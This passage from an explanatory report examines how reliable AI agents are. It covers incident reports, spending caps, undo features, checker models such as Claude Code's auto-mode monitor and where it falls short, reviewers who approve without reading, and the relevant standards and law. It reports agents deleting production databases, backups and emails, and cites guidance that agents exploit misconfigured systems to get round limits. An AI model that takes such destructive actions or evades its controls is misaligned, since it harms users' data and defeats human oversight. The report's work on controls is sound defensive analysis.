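Accident reports don't count the tasks that went well, so they can't give a failure rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one task in 5,300 if the cases came from a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells data security, including products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the cases.

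Dramatic stories spread even when they are wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* five weeks before its premiere. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the show and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gave TV4's explanation under the headline but told the AI version in the article.

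Early accounts can also overstate a real loss. Lemkin's agent said his data was permanently lost, and Crane wrote his account before Railway recovered the database. In both cases, the alarming version spread before the data was recovered.

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Lemkin, Yue, Crane and Baude all publicised their own, but the Amazon outage became public through unnamed employees. In March 2026 Fortune described a separate dispute about outages at Amazon's online store. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to CNBC. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that AI didn't cause it. Outsiders can't check either version without the company's records.

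Errors that are hard to notice are probably the least reported. For example, if an agent enters a wrong figure in a customer's account, nobody may ever trace the mistake to the agent.

### Incident databases and reporting rules

Public databases collect these stories and group related reports, so a company can look up how similar agents have failed before it gives one access to its systems. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and editors write the entries, a process that can be slow. Its entry on Yue's mail, *Incident 1542* (2026), dates from June, almost four months after the accident, and is based on a single news article.

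The OECD runs a faster monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories. Its speed makes it more likely to repeat mistakes in early news reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database reports that the agent tried to delete Yue's emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. Fortune quoted a speaker at a trade fair in March who said it had deleted her entire inbox.

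Neither database can include an accident that nobody has made public. Legal duties to report could fill that gap, but the main AI laws target worse harm. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. None of the five accidents would qualify. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents in high-risk uses such as medical devices and hiring, but an agent that maintains a company's database wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

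Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that accidentally destroys personal data must usually notify the regulator within 72 hours, whether a person or an agent deleted it. But regulators don't routinely publish these notices, and the duty doesn't apply when an agent sends a payment to the wrong person or deletes a year of lecture notes.

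## What agents would need before taking on more consequential work

The most useful measures limit the damage a mistake can do, whatever the agent's error rate. A payment cap would have done this for Lobstar Wilde. Checks that catch mistakes are the next most useful. Keeping logs and expanding an agent's responsibilities gradually mainly help people see whether the other measures are working. Pan and colleagues, whose September 2026 survey applies reliability engineering to AI, consider such controls sound practice but say that nobody has yet measured how much they improve reliability in real use.

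### Narrow permissions and spending caps

Suppose again that a success gains $10 and a failure can lose $10,000, so the agent breaks even at a 99.9% success rate. If the scaffold blocks payments above $100, a wrong payment loses at most $100 and the break-even rate drops to 91%. Without the cap, an agent that is right 91% of the time would have to eliminate about 99% of its errors to break even.

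Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as you would for a junior employee, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Software outside the agent should compare every action with a list of permitted tools, targets and amounts that the agent can't change. When one agent passes work to another, the software should check the original permission, not the first agent's summary of it.

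An agent also needs its own account. Many people lend an agent their login, so no one can tell from the records whether the person or the agent made a payment. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends giving agents separate identities and short-lived credentials that cover only the task at hand, unlike PocketOS's all-purpose token.

Agents sometimes look for ways around these limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigured systems. Narrow permissions also can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. A refund agent with a $100 cap can still reject a valid claim or email a customer's details to the wrong address. And every limit blocks some legitimate work, which staff then have to do.

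### Previews and undo

A preview shows what an action will do before it happens, for example that a command will delete 48,000 files. An undo feature reverses the action afterwards. A delay, such as the 48 hours that Railway now waits before erasing a volume, gives people time to notice a mistake. If people notice half of the remaining mistakes each day, a one-day delay lets them stop half of the mistakes and a two-day delay lets them stop three quarters.

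Being able to undo an agent's actions can also reduce how much checking they need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent can edit files inside a project without a safety check because programmers can review the changes and restore earlier versions. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes undo as especially important when no person reviews an agent's work.

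Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email the recipient has read or giving a drug the patient has taken. A company can still hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or send payments once a day, which gives a person or a program time to stop them. Restoring data can also do damage, since going back to last night's backup erases today's correct orders. Companies should practise restoring data before they rely on backups, because a backup can fail, as the broadcaster TV4 discovered.

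### Checkers that don't share the agent's mistakes

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its jobs wrong, and a checker examines every job before it takes effect. The checker catches 95% of the errors it can detect and wrongly flags 5% of the correct jobs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 jobs.

| | Checker can detect every kind of error | Checker shares the agent's blind spot on half the errors |
|---|---|---|
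| Wrong before the check | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 190 | 95 |
| Errors that remain | 10 (0.1%) | 105 (about 1%) |
| Correct jobs flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Jobs sent to a person | 680 (about 7%) | 585 (about 6%) |

A shared blind spot might come from two models misreading the same clause of the refund policy. If e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of detectable errors that the checker catches and s is the share of errors in the blind spot, the error rate after checking is

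e[s + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

Adding a checker can't remove errors that fall in a blind spot it shares with the agent. Even if it catches every other error, the remaining error rate equals the agent's original error rate multiplied by the share of its errors in that blind spot. For a checker that catches 99% of the errors it can detect to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.1%, the shared blind spot can contain only about 4% of the agent's errors.

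The person who reviews the flagged jobs can also miss errors. With no shared blind spot, 490 of the 680 flagged jobs are correct, so the reviewer gets used to approving flagged jobs. If the reviewer approves one in ten of the 190 wrong jobs, 19 more errors get through, nearly tripling the total that do.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second Claude model decides whether to allow riskier actions, such as running a command or changing files outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible explanation might lead it to allow something dangerous. In Anthropic's published tests, it performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the results from the agent's tools.

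The checker makes a quick first pass that flags anything doubtful, then examines the flagged actions more carefully. The second pass reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from about 7% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

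### People who approve without reading

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that rate doesn't show whether users are careless. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

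The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also has an interest in promoting auto mode. But these two factors probably can't explain such a large gap.

Having the testers as well as the checker would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16. People and models can therefore miss the same things, even though they work very differently.

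People may pay more attention when agents ask them to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, though they may reject some plans as a matter of taste. Too many requests also lead people to turn off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them disabled. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its own study suggests that this works only if the reviews are rare enough for people to read what they approve.

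### An agent that stops and asks

An agent can reduce the number of reviews by asking only when it is likely to fail. Suppose that asking costs $5 of somebody's time, a success gains $10 and a failure loses $10,000. By the break-even method, the agent should act without asking only if its chance of success is above

(10,000 − 5) / (10,000 + 10) = 99.85%.

An agent would need to tell a task with a 99.9% chance of success from one with a 99% chance. Current agents' confidence is only a moderately good guide to whether they succeed, and a firm would need thousands of graded tasks to check whether an agent that is "99.9% sure" succeeds that often.

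For high-stakes work, fixed rules are a better way to decide when an agent should stop. The scaffold can require approval for any payment above a limit, any irreversible action and any job with a missing file. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run.

A firm should also avoid penalising an agent for stopping and passing a task to a person when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour. A benchmark that scores it as a failure gives developers a reason to train agents to guess.

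An agent that asks a user for approval might also ask for a password, and NIST warns that such requests could let the agent act as the user. Agents should ask for approval through a channel where the user can approve an action without revealing any credentials.

### Stable behaviour after an update

Suppliers update their models often, and newer versions aren't always more reliable, so Princeton University recommends retesting agents at regular intervals.

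Small changes in an agent's failure rate are hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The firm would need about 600 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. But the old version would also fail at least once in 600 runs 45% of the time, so one failure wouldn't show that the update had made the agent worse.

A method that requires less grading is to give both versions the same live cases but carry out only the old version's actions. If they choose different refunds in 2% of 10,000 cases, staff need to grade only those 200 to learn which version is better. This doesn't reveal cases where both versions make the same mistake, so it measures the change in the error rate but not the rate itself.

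The agent's surroundings also change. A supplier might rename a database field, or a firm might rewrite its refund policy. Another reason to put permissions and spending caps first is that they need less retesting after a model update, because ordinary software enforces them the same way whichever model is running.

### Logs and live monitoring

A useful log records what the agent did, which version was running and who approved each action. It also records the work that went well, so that failures can be measured as a rate. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's records of self-driving tests, in which companies reported each time a car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Waymo's rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For agents, the equivalent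 of miles could be tasks, hours of work or tool calls.

Near misses are also worth recording, because if a barrier stops 99 of every 100 dangerous attempts, there will be 99 warnings for each accident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of an agent taking significant unauthorised action, and advise organisations to set criteria for recognising one. They also recommend testing the monitoring system.

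Live monitoring can detect a harmful sequence of ordinary steps. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and uploading it are each normal, but together they could be a data leak. Pan and colleagues suggest matching the response to the danger, from keeping more detailed logs to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system.

Monitoring works best against errors that repeat. If an agent has misread a refund policy and handles 50 cases an hour, catching the error after one hour instead of at the end of an eight-hour day prevents 350 wrong decisions. Monitoring does little against a single fast action, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, unless the monitor can block the action before it takes effect.

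### Extending autonomy in stages

Pan and colleagues advise starting agents on tasks where a person confirms the result, such as finding records of similar equipment failures. Irreversible actions should still require approval until the controls have worked reliably in real use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live work. They also warn that developers could game these scores or treat a good score as enough reason to deploy.

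Utah's prescription pilot shows how the stages can work, but also that the early record depends on reviewers noticing the agent's mistakes. A 99% approval rate could mean that the agent is very good or that the reviewers aren't reading its work. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, and never objected to correct work, a 1% objection rate would mean that the agent's true error rate was about 7%.

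A firm can measure how well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by occasionally adding a known error to the review queue, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The share of these errors that reviewers catch shows how far to trust their approvals. The firm should also extend the agent's autonomy one type of action at a time, and return to the previous stage after a serious failure or a change of model.

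### What older safety standards require

IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The worse the possible accident, the higher the level the function has to meet.

| Level | Highest failure rate for a function that acts on demand | Highest failure rate for one that works continuously |
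|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in a million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 figure as 1 in 100,000, which is the bottom of that level's range and not its limit.

Aviation regulators set a target failure rate for each level of severity. A catastrophic failure, such as one that causes a crash, should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The target is about one in 10 million hours for hazardous failures and about one in 100,000 for major ones.

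The SIL approach suits the barriers around an agent better than the agent itself. The agent is like the pressure in the tank, and a spending cap is like the valve. If an agent attempts a dangerous payment once in 1,000 jobs and the cap fails once in 1,000 attempts, a dangerous payment goes through about once in a million jobs, provided the two failures are independent. Anthropic's checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, so by the same measure it would fall just short of SIL 1. A low miss rate wouldn't be enough for certification, which also covers how engineers design and maintain a safety function.

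Aviation's rule against single points of failure also transfers to AI agents. Under that rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. PocketOS's set-up would have broken it because one request could delete both the database and its backups.

Software assurance methods transfer less well to agents. The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Regulators use this approach rather than assigning software a failure probability, because nobody can measure one as low as aviation requires. Developers can trace a spending cap this way, but they can't point to the part of a language model that implements a refund policy, because the model learned its behaviour from data.

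Pan and colleagues recommend that a firm write a more modest document, which they call a reliability case, before giving an agent more autonomy. For a refund agent, it might state that the agent handles claims up to $100, that any payment outside the policy counts as a failure, and that 3,000 graded cases support the claimed error rate. It would also list the changes that make this evidence out of date, such as a new model or refund policy.

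### Rules and standards in late 2026

The US has relied on voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. Schlenoff noted in a 2026 conference presentation that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

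The centre responsible for much of this work is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. It tests advanced systems under voluntary agreements with their developers, and part of its job is to oppose foreign rules that it considers burdensome. In October it helped write the joint guidance on agent incidents, which is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft report on attacks against agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. Neither document is binding. Princeton University asked NIST to go further and set out how reliable agents must be for different uses, as the SILs do for industrial equipment.

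The EU's AI Act creates binding duties for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and allow for human oversight. Deployers must assign competent people to that oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. It also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, though awareness alone may not keep people reading each request after they have seen dozens. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

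### Certification and insurance

A certificate may not show how often an agent fails. For example, auditors can certify a company under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how the company manages AI, not the error rate of any particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and combines insurance with audits that check agents against it.

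Insurers are divided on whether to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

Insurance can protect a firm from a ruinous loss, but it doesn't make an unprofitable agent profitable. If an agent fails once in 1,000 jobs and each failure costs $10,000, the insurer has to charge at least $10 a job to cover claims, which is the whole gain from a successful job in the earlier example. One faulty model update could also cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day, which is much harder to insure than the same number of unrelated accidents.

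### Who is liable

When an agent makes a mistake, the company using it will usually be the first to have to answer to customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Rabanser and colleagues describe the chatbot's error as a failure of predictability, because the chatbot gave no sign that it might be wrong. The case is only a guide to how a court might treat an agent's actions, since it concerned a chatbot's advice and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

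Other laws have a similar effect. Almost every US state has adopted a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract that no person has reviewed. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously.

Customers may also be able to claim from an agent's maker. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving negligence. But the rules protect individuals and exclude purely business losses. A company in PocketOS's position would still depend on its contract with the supplier, which may cap what it can recover.

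### Whether better models will be enough

Some people expect models to improve until agents make so few mistakes that they need few of these controls. Recent progress partly supports this view. If the length of tasks agents can complete keeps growing at the current pace, their failure rate on a given kind of task could fall tenfold in less than two years.

Researchers at Princeton University consider reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% implausible without research aimed specifically at it. They note that calibration and safety have improved while consistency and discrimination have not, which suggests that developers have trained for the first two but not the others. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because developers could also train models to be consistent. But even a much better model would need outside controls until testing showed that its failures were rare enough.

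The best test of whether better models alone will make agents reliable enough would use easy tasks. If they will, the failure rate on work that agents already complete 99% of the time should keep falling with each generation. If it levels off at, say, one in 200, further progress will have to come from checks and limits. The test would take thousands of short tasks with reliable answers, which current benchmarks don't have.

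Others hold that people should make the most consequential decisions, however low an agent's error rate. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it considers it unethical for a machine to decide who dies. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. On this view, someone who loses a home or is refused treatment is owed a decision from a person who can explain it and answer for it, even if software would be right more often.

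One objection to leaving diagnoses to doctors is that more patients will die if an agent makes half as many errors as doctors do. A hospital could prevent some of these deaths by showing doctors the agent's recommendation before they decide. But the doctors need enough time and information to disagree with it. A doctor who signs 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read a patient's history.
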